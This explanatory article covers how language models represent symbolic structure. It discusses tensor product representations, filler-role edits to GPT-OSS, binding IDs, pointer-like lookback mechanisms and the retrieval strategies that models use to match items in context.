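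The transformer also differs from the network in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, which has one node per thought. It applies the same matrices at every position, and Griffiths and colleagues compare attention to the way a computer looks up an address in memory, since information at one position can direct the model to another. This makes structured processing easier to achieve, but doesn't show that a trained model does it. For language models, even the first premise has to be measured, because Fodor and Pylyshyn took it from everyday experience of people, which is no guide to what a network can do.

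### Eliminate, implement or approximate?

Replies to the third premise have led to three main positions on how neural networks relate to symbol systems.

**Eliminativism** holds that theories of the mind can do without symbols. McCoy and colleagues associate it with Rumelhart and McClelland, whose 1986 model of the English past tense shows why the view is appealing. Young children often say "went" correctly, then start saying "goed", and later return to "went". The traditional explanation is that they have learned a rule with a variable, "the past tense of x is x + ed", which temporarily overrides the exception. Smolensky's account of the network model doesn't need this rule. As the child learns more regular verbs, the connections that favour "-ed" become strong enough to produce "goed", until further practice corrects the error. For an eliminativist, the rule is at best a rough summary of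 what the connections do.

**Implementationalism** is the view that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one, in which case the symbolic description is exactly right. Fodor, Pylyshyn and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus hold this view. Smolensky compares it to the programming language Lisp. If a computer implements Lisp correctly, a programmer can work out from the language's definition exactly what a Lisp program will do, whatever circuits the computer uses.

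**Limitivism**, Smolensky's own position, holds that networks approximate symbol systems. He compares symbolic rules to Newton's laws, which are only approximately true. Quantum theory and relativity explain why Newton's laws are nearly correct for large, slow objects and why they fail elsewhere. A network's behaviour would match symbolic rules exactly only in some limit. The limits he suggests include infinitely many units, unlimited learning time, and no overlap between the vectors stored in memory. Eliminating overlap would remove the interference that superposition causes.

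The positions predict different patterns of error. If eliminativism is right, a symbolic description should fit a network only in places, and more or less by accident. If implementationalism is right, the description should fit exactly, apart from hardware faults. If limitivism is right, the description should fit closely, and the errors should shrink as the network approaches the limit.

McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, argue that their results favour limitivism. They used their formula to change individual fillers or roles in GPT-OSS's vectors while the model worked on arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. In about 90% of cases, averaged over 31 types of edit, the model then answered as if the same change had been made to its input.

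They also trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that a language model computes at the full stop. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, the network's accuracy was 0.71 with the model's own vectors but 0.96 with the formula's approximations of them. This is surprising because the network had been trained on the model's own vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that these vectors contain a slightly blurred version of a symbolic structure, which the formula sharpens.

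This is strong evidence against eliminativism for these tasks, although the researchers chose tasks that people have long regarded as symbolic. The evidence against implementationalism is weaker, because edits could also fail 10% of the time if the model had an exact symbol system and the researchers had chosen slightly wrong roles to describe it. McCoy and colleagues also don't commit to a particular limit. A more direct test would be to check whether the errors shrink steadily as models become larger or train for longer.

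### Symbols in the task or in the mechanism?

Griffiths and colleagues suggest that part of the disagreement comes from mixing up the three levels of explanation proposed by the vision scientist David Marr. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, the algorithmic level describes the representations and processes it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical machinery. For example, aerodynamics explains why a bird can fly, while feathers and muscles explain how.

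They place symbols at the computational level. People and language models both have to handle symbolic systems such as grammar, mathematics and computer code, so these systems help explain what both do. On this view, neural networks are the better account of how they do it.

Their main reason is that neural networks now produce behaviour that once seemed to require symbols inside the system. For example, about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a syntactic structure that did not appear in its training data. Griffiths and colleagues don't rule out symbols at the algorithmic level, but say the case for them will need new kinds of evidence, such as a better understanding of how networks produce this behaviour. The edits to GPT-OSS are evidence of this kind. McCoy is an author of both papers.

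A symbolic description at the computational level would be true even of the network that memorised 500 sentences, because a grammar describes the task that this network performs. Such a description therefore can't show whether a model's vectors have symbolic structure.

One system can also look discrete at one level and graded at another. *Not-So-Strange Love* (McCoy, 2026) describes a network trained on many invented languages whose syllables followed a formal linguistic theory. The network could then learn the syllable patterns of a new language from 100 examples, while a standard network needed 20,000. It could also learn languages that the theory says are impossible, but it needed far more data to do so, which means that a strict prohibition in the theory became a strong bias in the network.

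Boleda calls language models a synthesis of the symbolic and continuous traditions, partly because language has both discrete and continuous features. English requires "is" in "a student is crossing the street", but allows either "is" or "are" after "a group of students". Word meanings are even less clear-cut. A model that can behave almost discretely in some cases and continuously in others suits language well.

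Boleda considers a network nearly discrete where a small part of it plays a causal, interpretable role in handling a single piece of linguistic information. In one pre-transformer translation network, changing a single neuron's activation at the word "supported" switched the French translation from the past tense ("a appuyé") to the present ("appuie"). Boleda also cites attention heads that follow particular grammatical relations, and circuits that combine several such heads.

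This is good evidence for discrete units, but being discrete is only one of the five conditions. For example, a neuron that switches the tense doesn't encode who supported whom.

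## Can one vector hold who did what to whom?

If a model represented "cats chase dogs" by adding its vectors for the three words, "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector, and no later layer could recover which animals were chasing. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A network has to represent which filler (cats or dogs) goes with which role (chaser or chased), as well as which fillers and roles are present.

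A transformer partly avoids the problem by keeping a separate vector for each token. But it still predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, so attention has to bring whatever information about both animals the prediction requires into that one vector.

A network could have a separate vector for every combination of word and role, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", so that the sums for the two sentences would differ. But 50,000 words and 20 roles would require a million vectors, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about unrelated units such as "John as lover" would apply to all of them.

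### Tensor product representations

Paul Smolensky proposed a solution that needs fewer vectors in the late 1980s. In a tensor product representation (TPR), each filler and each role has its own vector, and the network computes the code for a pair from the two. The same 50,000 words and 20 roles then need only 50,020 vectors.

The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every entry of the filler vector by every entry of the role vector and arranges the results in a table. For example, let "cats" be (1, 0) and "dogs" (0, 1), and let subject be (1, 0) and object (1, 1). Writing each row of a table in its own brackets, "cats chase dogs" becomes:

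cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [1, 1]] = [[1, 0], [1, 1]]

This example omits the verb to keep the tables small. "Dogs chase cats" becomes [[1, 1], [1, 0]], so the two sentences now have different codes.

Recovering a filler is called unbinding, and it uses one vector per role. The unbinding vector for the subject is (1, −1), because its dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Multiplying the table by it therefore cancels whatever is in the object role and leaves the subject. Multiplying by (0, 1) recovers the object in the same way.

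| Sentence | Code | Times (1, −1), for the subject | Times (0, 1), for the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | [[1, 0], [1, 1]] | (1, 0), "cats" | (0, 1), "dogs" |
| Dogs chase cats | [[1, 1], [1, 0]] | (0, 1), "dogs" | (1, 0), "cats" |

Unbinding is exact only if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors with two entries allow at most two such roles, so adding the verb as a third role would require vectors with at least three entries. With more roles than entries, unbinding becomes approximate, for much the same reason that overlapping features interfere in superposition.

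A network's vectors are unlikely to look like these tidy tables, even if they have the same structure. The full formula therefore includes a linear transformation:

h = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ and rᵢ are the filler and role vectors, and b is a constant. W flattens the table into a list, then stretches, rotates and resizes it. After this step, no single number in h has to mean anything by itself.

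### Fitting the formula to a network

Smolensky offered TPRs as a way to design networks. McCoy and colleagues asked whether ordinary networks learn them unprompted, using a method called DISCOVER:

1. They collect a network's vectors for many inputs.
2. They choose a role scheme, which is a rule that assigns a role to every filler.
3. They adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the network's.
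4. For new inputs, they give the formula's vectors to the rest of the network in place of its own, and count how often the output is entirely correct.

The last step makes this a more demanding test than an ordinary probe, which has to find only one property in a vector. The formula has to supply everything the rest of the network needs for the task.

In the first tests, small networks copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. Interleaving alternates between the start and end of the list, so Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. The tests used five role schemes.

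| Role scheme | Role of M in the list Q M Z C |
|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Second |
| Right-to-left | Third from last |
| Bidirectional | Second and third from last |
| Wickelroles | Between Q and Z |
| Bag-of-words | Present |

The bag-of-words scheme is a control, because giving every letter the same role amounts to plain addition.

McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of each of four kinds of network on each task. With bidirectional roles, average accuracy was above 0.99 for eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 0.973 for the other. The bag-of-words scheme did poorly on all twelve, but much better on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. So the networks relied on structure mainly when their task required it.

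A good fit was not guaranteed. With left-to-right roles, for instance, the formula can produce only vectors that satisfy equations like this one:

(Q M Z) − (Q S) + (V S) = (V M Z)

The Q and S terms cancel, leaving V first, M second and Z third. Left-to-right roles fit poorly for recurrent networks that reversed lists, but right-to-left roles fit nearly as well as bidirectional ones.

### What a full stop stores

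In a language model that generates text, the full stop is the first position where information about the whole sentence is available. McCoy and colleagues took the vector at this position from seven open models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b. They trained a separate network, a decoder, to reconstruct the text from that single vector.

At every layer tested, the decoder reconstructed all of the simple sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet". It usually reconstructed more than 85% of noun lists and more than half of a set of complex sentences with relative clauses, passives and conjunctions, even though one wrong word counted as a failure. So a single vector can hold who did what to whom, at least in a short sentence.

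The formula also reproduced these vectors well enough for the decoder to work. With subject, verb and object as the roles, the decoder again reconstructed every simple sentence.

For complex sentences, McCoy and colleagues compared bidirectional word order with syntactic roles, which describe a word's place in a dependency tree. Word order consistently did much better. This surprised them, and they suspected it was because the decoder had to write the words in order. They trained new decoders to write out the sentence's parse tree instead, but word order still did better. They concluded that the vectors at full stops mainly encode the sequence of words, and that a decoder may work out the grammar from that sequence.

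When the simple sentences all follow the same pattern, the subject is always the second word, so a perfect fit can't show that the model has a grammatical category of subject. Also, the decoder is a new network, so its success doesn't show that the language model itself uses the structure.

### Replacing the vectors of GPT-OSS

A larger experiment used no separate decoder. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20b six tasks: arithmetic with two operations, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. For each task, they fitted one formula per layer. They then replaced the model's vectors with the formulas' vectors in all 25 layers, for every token that could differ between prompts, and had the model answer from those. The instructions and worked examples kept their original vectors.

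The best role scheme assumed that each token's vector contains that token and all the earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" would contain "spy" in the role "subject noun, as stored at the object noun". With these roles, GPT-OSS's accuracy was within 2.36 percentage points of normal on every task, and the gap was largest in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector stored only its own token did worse, so the vectors do combine several filler-role pairs. Roles based on word order alone also worked fairly well, particularly for the sentence tasks.

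### Editing one part of a representation

Because a TPR is a sum, a researcher can subtract one filler-role pair and add another. To move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the pair for "polite" as object adjective and added the pair for "polite" as subject adjective. GPT-OSS then usually responded as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

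They tried each of the 31 kinds of edit 100 times. The average success rate of about 90% covers results such as these:

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Change which function a Python program calls | 0.95 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 0.980 |
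| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 0.958 |

The edits to relative clauses are impressive because the model was putting sentences into the present tense, so moving the clause required one of its verbs to change between singular and plural. GPT-OSS uses rotary position encoding, which affects only queries and keys, so it must have learned the roles in its residual stream.

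These edits changed the vectors of many tokens at once. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the vectors of the word in question, changing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. A word's identity is therefore stored mostly in its own vectors, while information about its place in the structure is spread over the tokens that follow. A single vector can hold a whole sentence, but GPT-OSS doesn't rely on one vector for the sentence's structure.

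McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the edits only changed word order. In the passive and present-tense tasks, edits that followed the sentence's grammar succeeded, while those that followed only linear order mostly failed. This differs from the result for full stops, perhaps because grammatical roles are more prominent at other tokens or when the task depends on them.

### Blurred symbols or removed noise?

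McCoy and colleagues based their case for limitivism partly on the decoder for complex sentences, which was more accurate with the formula's vectors (0.96) than with GPT-OSS's own (0.71). They took this to mean that the formula sharpens a blurred symbolic structure.

A more ordinary explanation is that fitting a formula to scattered data removes the scatter, whatever its source. Suppose one entry of the vector averages +1 when the subject is "cats" and −1 when it is "dogs", and other influences make it vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. A decoder that uses the sign of this entry will be right 84% of the time on the real vectors, but always right on the averages. The formula also has the advantage of taking the correct words and roles as input, so it doesn't need to identify the sentence the model was given.

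Both explanations imply that the model's own vectors contain role-filler sums, because the decoder learned to use the sums from those vectors. McCoy and colleagues even list zero noise as one of the limits in which a network might become exactly symbolic. The explanations differ on what else the vectors contain. It could be a defect in the symbols, or unrelated information, such as the model's predictions about the next sentence, stored alongside intact symbols.

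In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted the formula to the vectors at the full stops of sentences like "the actor will see the chef". It explained between 64 and 74% of the variation in three language models. The rest of the variation can't be random, because only three words changed between sentences and a model computes essentially the same vector whenever it processes the same sentence. Unless the fit was poor, it must reflect particular combinations of words, such as how likely an actor is to teach a chef. Representing that would be useful to a model, so the unexplained variation needn't be a failure to represent symbols.

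GPT-OSS got only 76% of the syllogisms right. If blurred symbols were causing its mistakes, the formula's sharper vectors should have helped, but they changed its accuracy by no more than 2.36 points on any task. Most of its mistakes on syllogisms therefore probably come from how it processes the premises rather than how it represents them.

The jump from 0.71 to 0.96 is therefore good evidence that the vectors contain role-filler structure, but weak evidence that this structure is blurred in a way that affects the model.

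### How much does a good fit prove?

The researchers choose the roles, so they can find only structure they already have in mind. McCoy and colleagues reply that they wanted to know how networks represent structure, and that this is easiest to study where the structure is obvious. They also point to an earlier version of the method that learned its own roles. Still, a role scheme may fit well even if it includes information the network doesn't encode. If a network encoded only left-to-right positions, bidirectional roles would fit it perfectly, because they include left-to-right positions.

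Two comparisons suggest that having many roles isn't enough to make a scheme fit well. For the letter networks, the 21 bidirectional roles fitted better than the 729 Wickelroles. For lists of nouns, a bidirectional scheme with 12 roles did much better than a scheme with 301, which defined each word's role by the word before it.

In the GPT-OSS experiments, however, the winning scheme had the most roles in five of the six tasks. The researchers had also built a good deal of their own analysis into its roles. In arithmetic, for example, a number's role recorded whether it was negative and which operators had come before it. The result is still informative, because details absent from the model's vectors would not have helped the formula match them. But it doesn't show how much of this analysis the model had done itself.

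A subtler problem is that W can give every filler-role pair its own unrelated vector if the filler and role vectors have enough dimensions. The formula then becomes a sum of units like "cats as subject", which TPRs were supposed to improve on. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that their fits could degenerate in this way.

Research on a model trained on the board game Othello shows that a good fit may prove little. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained to predict legal moves from records of games, without any description of the board. Earlier researchers had found 192 directions in its vectors, one for each of the 64 squares in each of three states (empty, current player's piece or opponent's piece). *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) replaced these with a probe that had one vector per square and one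 per state. The probe identified a square's state with 99% accuracy, using 57.5% as many learned numbers as the separate directions.

As a control, Lee and colleagues made artificial vectors in which every combination of square and state had its own random code. The same kind of probe was 99% accurate on those too, although the codes had no parts in common. So accuracy alone can't show that a network builds its pairs from shared fillers and roles.

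OthelloGPT did differ from the control in how the probe's square vectors were arranged. In OthelloGPT, about 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares touching that square on the board, while in the control many more of them belonged to unrelated squares. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in their vectors' similarity, compared with 24% in the control.

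Lee and colleagues also changed the piece on a square by swapping one role-filler pair for another, and the model's predicted moves changed almost exactly as the rules require. But edits along the ordinary linear directions worked about as well. They claim only that OthelloGPT's 192 directions can be broken down into shared factors, not that the model itself represents the board as a TPR.

The edits to GPT-OSS have a similar weakness. Subtracting "cats as subject" and adding "dogs as subject" would work even if the two were unrelated units with no parts in common. The best evidence for shared parts is still McCoy and colleagues' test on filler-role pairs that were left out of the fitting, although its results for some of the letter networks varied a lot between runs.

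Zhang and McCoy ran a similar test on three embedding models, which turn a sentence into one vector for uses such as search. They fitted the formula to sentences in which seven nouns never appeared as subjects and seven others never appeared as objects. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the vectors for sentences with the left-out combinations of noun and role, compared with 97% for other sentences. When they ran the test on small recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of digits, 82 to 100% of the outputs were correct, depending on the network and task.

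The materials were also very regular. The sentences came from small grammars, every word in the GPT-OSS tasks was a single token, and a short conventional program could solve all the tasks perfectly. McCoy and colleagues accept that most ordinary language is only partly systematic and leave that kind of language to future research.

Finally, the formula describes finished vectors, not how a network produces them. Most networks have no step that computes a tensor product. McCoy and colleagues also can't say exactly which code a network uses, because the other major proposals for storing symbols in vectors are special cases of their formula.

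### One structure behind four methods

Zhang and McCoy showed mathematically that several familiar interpretability methods should work on a model's vectors if those vectors are tensor product representations (TPRs). They then built a version of each method from a fitted formula.

**Analogies** work because most of the terms cancel. Changing the subject of a sentence from "doctor" to "lawyer" changes its vector by

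W((lawyer − doctor) ⊗ subject)

This is the same whether the sentence continues "will see the chef" or "will help the student". Offsets computed from the formula were at least as accurate as those computed in the usual way from the vectors of two other sentences.

**Probes** correspond to unbinding. Zhang and McCoy approximately inverted W, multiplied the result by a role's unbinding vector, and compared the product with every filler vector. These steps are all linear, so they can be combined into a single linear probe that needs no separate training on labelled examples. On the embedding model EmbeddingGemma, this probe identified the subject 100% of the time, compared with 99.8% for an ordinary trained probe. On ModernBERT, the constructed probe scored 89.6% and the trained probe 99.3%.

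Sparse autoencoders can have one feature for each pair, such as "actor as subject". The versions built from the formula explained an average of 96% of the variation in the models' vectors, slightly less than autoencoders trained in the usual way. If this account is right, two separate features, such as "actor as subject" and "actor as object", may share a part that the autoencoder's list of features doesn't show.

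**Patching** replaces one filler with another. Zhang and McCoy used prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". They calculated the patch from the formula instead of taking it from a second run on a prompt about an actor. Across layers and positions, the effects of the calculated patches and those taken from a second run correlated above 0.999 in all three language models.

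This unification is useful, but it doesn't independently confirm binding. Analogies, features for pairs and patching would all work on any sum of filler-role pairs, even if "lawyer as subject" and "lawyer as object" had nothing in common. The linear representation hypothesis already describes vectors as sums. TPRs add an account of how the terms of the sum are related, and the tests with left-out pairs are more relevant to that account. The language-model tests were also easy for the four methods, since they used sentences with one fixed pattern.

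### Is attention a form of unbinding?

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) proposes a theoretical account of attention in which keys represent roles, values represent fillers, and a query retrieves the filler of a particular role. The residual stream then adds up the results from many heads and layers.

The comparison is exact if one removes the softmax and the scaling from attention. A head's result at one position would then be

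Σ (q · kⱼ) vⱼ = (Σ vⱼ ⊗ kⱼ) q

The part in brackets on the right is a TPR with values as fillers and keys as roles, and q is the unbinding vector. In the earlier example, the keys would be (1, 0) for the subject and (1, 1) for the object, and the values would be the vectors for "cats" and "dogs". The query (1, −1) gives scores of 1 and 0, so the head retrieves the vector for "cats" exactly.

With the softmax restored (but still no scaling), those scores become weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the head retrieves a blend of both animals. If the query is five times as long, the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, which is close to clean unbinding. This is why Dhayalkar calls attention "soft" unbinding. The approximation should be best when keys for different roles are nearly perpendicular, attention is concentrated on a few positions, and normalisation keeps the geometry of the vectors consistent. Otherwise,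 a head may mix up its fillers, which Dhayalkar suggests is one reason language models sometimes confuse variables.

The account fits heads specialized for a particular kind of token, such as the Llama heads that attend to the fruits in a list when the prompt is a request for fruits, but it fits attention sinks badly, because a head's attention is then highly concentrated without retrieving a useful filler.

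Attention also solves an easier problem than the one TPRs were designed for. "Cats" and "dogs" are at different positions, each with its own key and value, so the attention head only has to select between separate vectors. The harder problem is storing both words in one vector afterwards while preserving which role each one has.

Attention could solve that as well, without computing a tensor product. For a fixed role r, the formula amounts to multiplying the filler by a matrix:

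W(f ⊗ r) = Mᵣ f

A head's value-output circuit is also a fixed matrix that multiplies whatever the head reads. If one head reads the subject and another reads the object, they add M₁ × cats + M₂ × dogs to the vector at the current position, which has the same form as a TPR with two roles. A transformer could therefore bind fillers to roles this way. To show that a trained model does, researchers would have to find heads whose matrices match the roles in a fitted formula, then check that disabling one of them removes the corresponding filler.

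## How does a model find which item belongs with which?

A model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" has to answer "Ann", not "Pete". The pairs exist only in this text, so the model has to represent them in its activations. It could store both pairs in one vector, as in a tensor product representation, or spread them over the vectors of several tokens.

Because of the causal mask, the vector at "pie" is the first that can hold information about both Ann and pie. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) reviews earlier studies which found that models gather information about a group of items at the group's last item. Attention can then retrieve that information to answer a question.

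The simplest scheme would be to copy "Ann" into the vector at "pie". The first detailed experiments pointed to something more abstract.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives each pair a tag, which they call a binding ID, and adds it to the vectors of both members:

vector at "Ann" = content of "Ann" + e₂

vector at "pie" = content of "pie" + a₂

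Here e₂ and a₂ are the two halves of the second pair's ID, one for the person and one for the food. To answer the question, the model finds the ID at "pie" and looks for the person with the matching half. The ID would be the same for any pair in second place, because it contains nothing about Ann or pies.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights. They told the model, for example, that one person lives in the capital of France and another in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They first replaced the vectors at one country with vectors from the same place in another prompt. If a vector holds only a country and an ID, the model should pair the new country with the person who was paired with the old one, and it did. In the running example, this is like replacing the vectors at "pie" with those at "ale" in "Tim loves tea,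 Joe loves ale", after which the model answers that Ann loves ale.

Feng and Steinhardt next tested whether the model pairs items by position. The rotary encoding in these models acts only on queries and keys, so a researcher can make a vector appear to be elsewhere in the text without changing the vector itself. They gradually moved the two people's vectors past each other until the vectors had traded places, and did the same with the countries. If the model paired items by their distance in the text, its answers should have flipped, but they hardly changed. Countries that were moved later in the text became somewhat more likely as answers, whichever person the question was about.

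The most direct test changed the IDs without changing the content. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between the second item's vector and the first's over 500 samples, so that the names and countries cancelled out. They added this difference to the first item's vector and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the two IDs. The table shows the proportion of answers that still matched the original text, corrected for the model's general preference for some answers.

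| Vectors edited | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Scores near zero mean that the model consistently gave the other person's country. If the edit had merely damaged the model, it would have chosen at random between the two countries and scored near 0.5. Editing both sides restored the original pairs, as expected if the model pairs items by matching their tags. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

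The IDs also worked across tasks. In prompts with three people and countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs with ones estimated from other material. Accuracy was 0.80 with IDs from sentences about people and fruit, and 0.71 with IDs from coloured shapes, compared with 0.88 with the prompts' own IDs and 0.30, about chance, with no IDs. The edits also became more reliable in larger models. These results are good evidence for a tag that doesn't depend on the items it joins.

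The IDs aren't discrete, though, since mixtures of ID vectors also worked as IDs if the two pairs' IDs were far enough apart. When they were close together, the model did no better than chance. Models also don't always use IDs. On a multiple-choice task, a related model with 13 billion weights bound each answer's letter directly to its text.

### Pointers and addresses

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) shows how models use such tags to fetch an answer. The paper calls the tags ordering IDs because they encode whether an item came first or second. This fits the position test, which changed the vectors' apparent positions but not the record of order already inside them.

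Prakash and colleagues describe a mechanism they call a lookback, in which the model copies a piece of reference information, such as an ordering ID, to two tokens. One copy, the address, is stored in the earlier token's vector alongside the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head at the later token turns the pointer into a query, which matches the key made from the address, and the head copies the payload to the later token. Programmers call this step dereferencing, which means following a pointer to the data stored at its address.

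For the running example, the simplest version would be:

1. While processing the statement, the model marks "Ann" and "pie" as members of the second pair.
2. At the question, attention matches "pie" with the earlier "pie" and brings the pointer "second" to the final position.
3. A head at the final position uses "second" as its query, finds the person with the matching key and copies "Ann".

Prakash and colleagues tested for pointers with stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one story, Bob's beer comes first and Carla's coffee second, and the right answer to a question about Carla is "coffee". In another, the characters appear in the opposite order with new drinks, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink. They copied the vector at the final position from the "tea" story into the "coffee" story.

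In Llama-3-70B, copying the vector at any layer between 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The vector evidently contained a pointer to the first drink, which the model followed in the story it was processing. Beyond layer 56, copying the vector produced "tea", because by then it contained the drink itself. The model must therefore have followed the pointer between layers 52 and 56.

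This is unusually strong evidence, because neither general damage nor a copied answer would produce "beer". However, the stories had only two characters, so a pointer only had to distinguish "first" from "second".

### Three ways to find a partner

Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked whether position is still enough to match items when a text contains up to 20 groups of them. They distinguish three kinds of retrieval.

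**Positional** retrieval uses the group's place in the list, as in the steps above.

**Lexical** retrieval uses the word in the question. For "What does Ann love?", a head can attend to the food whose vector contains "Ann". This can't work for "Who loves pie?", because the causal mask keeps "pie" out of the vector at "Ann".

**Reflexive** retrieval uses a pointer to the answer's own token. The vector at the first "pie" can contain a pointer to "Ann". When the question mentions pie, the model retrieves that pointer, uses it to find "Ann", and copies the name.

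In ordinary text, all three lead to the same answer. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts in which the three would lead to different answers. In one pair, the first prompt was "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", with a question about what Tim loves. The second was "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann. They copied the vector at the final position from the second prompt into the first, at the last layer before the model fetches its answer.

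| What the copied vector contains | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|
| "The second group" (positional) | jam |
| "Ann's partner" (lexical) | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | tea |

The reflexive answer is ambiguous, because the copied vector could contain the word "pie" itself rather than a pointer to it. To test this, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which doesn't appear in the original prompt. The model didn't answer "cod" at first, but it did when they copied the vector one layer later. The vector at the earlier layer therefore contained a pointer with no target in the original prompt, rather than the answer itself.

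Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with between 2 and 72 billion weights. They tested two of the models on all ten tasks and the other seven on two tasks. When the list had 20 groups, position largely determined the answer near the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. The other mechanisms accounted for the rest, mainly the lexical one when the answer came last in its group and the reflexive one when it came first.

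The 20% counts only answers from exactly the right position. Many of the answers that fitted none of the mechanisms came from nearby groups, so the positional signal was blurred rather than absent. The researchers built this into a simple formula for how strongly the model favours group i:

score(i) = w_P · N(i; p, σ²) + w_L · [i = l] + w_R · [i = r]

N is a bell curve centred on p, the group that the positional signal indicates, and its width σ is greatest for groups near the middle. The lexical and reflexive signals indicate groups l and r, respectively. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so each of these two signals contributes only at the group it indicates. The researchers fitted the weights w to the model's behaviour.

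An example with invented numbers shows why the spikes help. Suppose the answer is in the tenth of 20 groups, and the positional signal gives that group a score of 2, its two neighbours 1.5 each and the rest 0. After a softmax, the right group has a probability of only 22%. If a lexical or reflexive spike adds 3 to its score, the probability rises to 85%.

The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to those of Gemma 2 2B, where 1 means identical probabilities. This measures how well the formula imitates the model, not how often the model is right. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50). Replacing the bell curve in the full formula with an exact position lowered its score to 0.85, so the blur in the positional signal matters too.

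### What is left of the clean pointer?

The formula combines a broad preference for one part of the list with two sharper preferences for particular items, whereas a pointer in a computer program picks out one location. The signals also interact in ways the formula omits. For example, a lexical spike is larger when it is near the position that the positional signal favours.

This doesn't refute the earlier experiments. With only two groups, a positional signal has little room to blur, so it can look like an exact pointer. The researchers also created the disagreement between signals. In "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", every signal favours Ann as the one who loves pie, and having several signals may make the model more reliable. But a model that mixes signals should make mistakes that an exact pointer wouldn't, such as naming the person next to the right one in a long list.

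It also matters which signal dominates. Positional retrieval is abstract, because "the second group" means the same thing whatever the group contains. Lexical retrieval depends on the words, so similar words can interfere with each other.

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, found that the balance among the three mechanisms depends on a model's architecture. They repeated the test on 22 models from eight families, using 29 tasks with 20 items each. The positional mechanism explained the most answers in all 13 models that apply standard rotary encoding in every layer. The lexical or the reflexive mechanism explained the most in all nine models that vary or omit position encoding in some layers, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The positional mechanism's share of the answers that the three mechanisms explain ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in Gemma 4 2B. These figures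 cover the whole list, so they don't contradict the 20% for the middle of the list.

The families differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that differed only in their attention and position encoding. Limiting some layers to nearby tokens didn't reduce the use of position. When position encoding was also removed from the remaining layers, the ratio of positional to other retrieval fell by about half, from 0.30 to 0.14. On long texts, models with both changes were better at finding several relevant items but worse at telling similar ones apart, as one would expect if they search by content.

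### A transformer that learns to follow assignments

These studies examined models that were already trained. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer from scratch to see how binding develops. It had 12 layers and 37.8 million weights, and was trained on 450,000 short programs. Each program had 16 assignments and ended with a request for the value of one variable. For example, if a program contains "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", the value of z is 8. The model had to follow chains of up to four assignments and ignore irrelevant ones.

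Accuracy rose in three phases:

1. For the first 800 training steps, the model was right about 12% of the time. It had learned only that the answer is a digit.
2. Accuracy then jumped to about 56%. The model had learned to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This often worked because long chains tended to start early in the program.
3. Much later in training, accuracy jumped again and eventually exceeded 99.9%, whatever the length of the chain or the line with the answer.

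To find out how the final model did this, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and patched in the resulting activations one place at a time. When the answer wasn't on the first two lines, the number moved along the chain. In the example, it would move from "8" to the "b" in "q = b", then to the "q" in "z = q", and then to the request. Head 5 in layer 6 was the most important for the first step. The next two steps relied mainly on three heads, one each in layers 7, 8 and 9, and three heads in layer 11 brought the number to the output. The head in layer 8 took part in two steps, which suggests that the model represents a variable's value similarly at each link of the chain.

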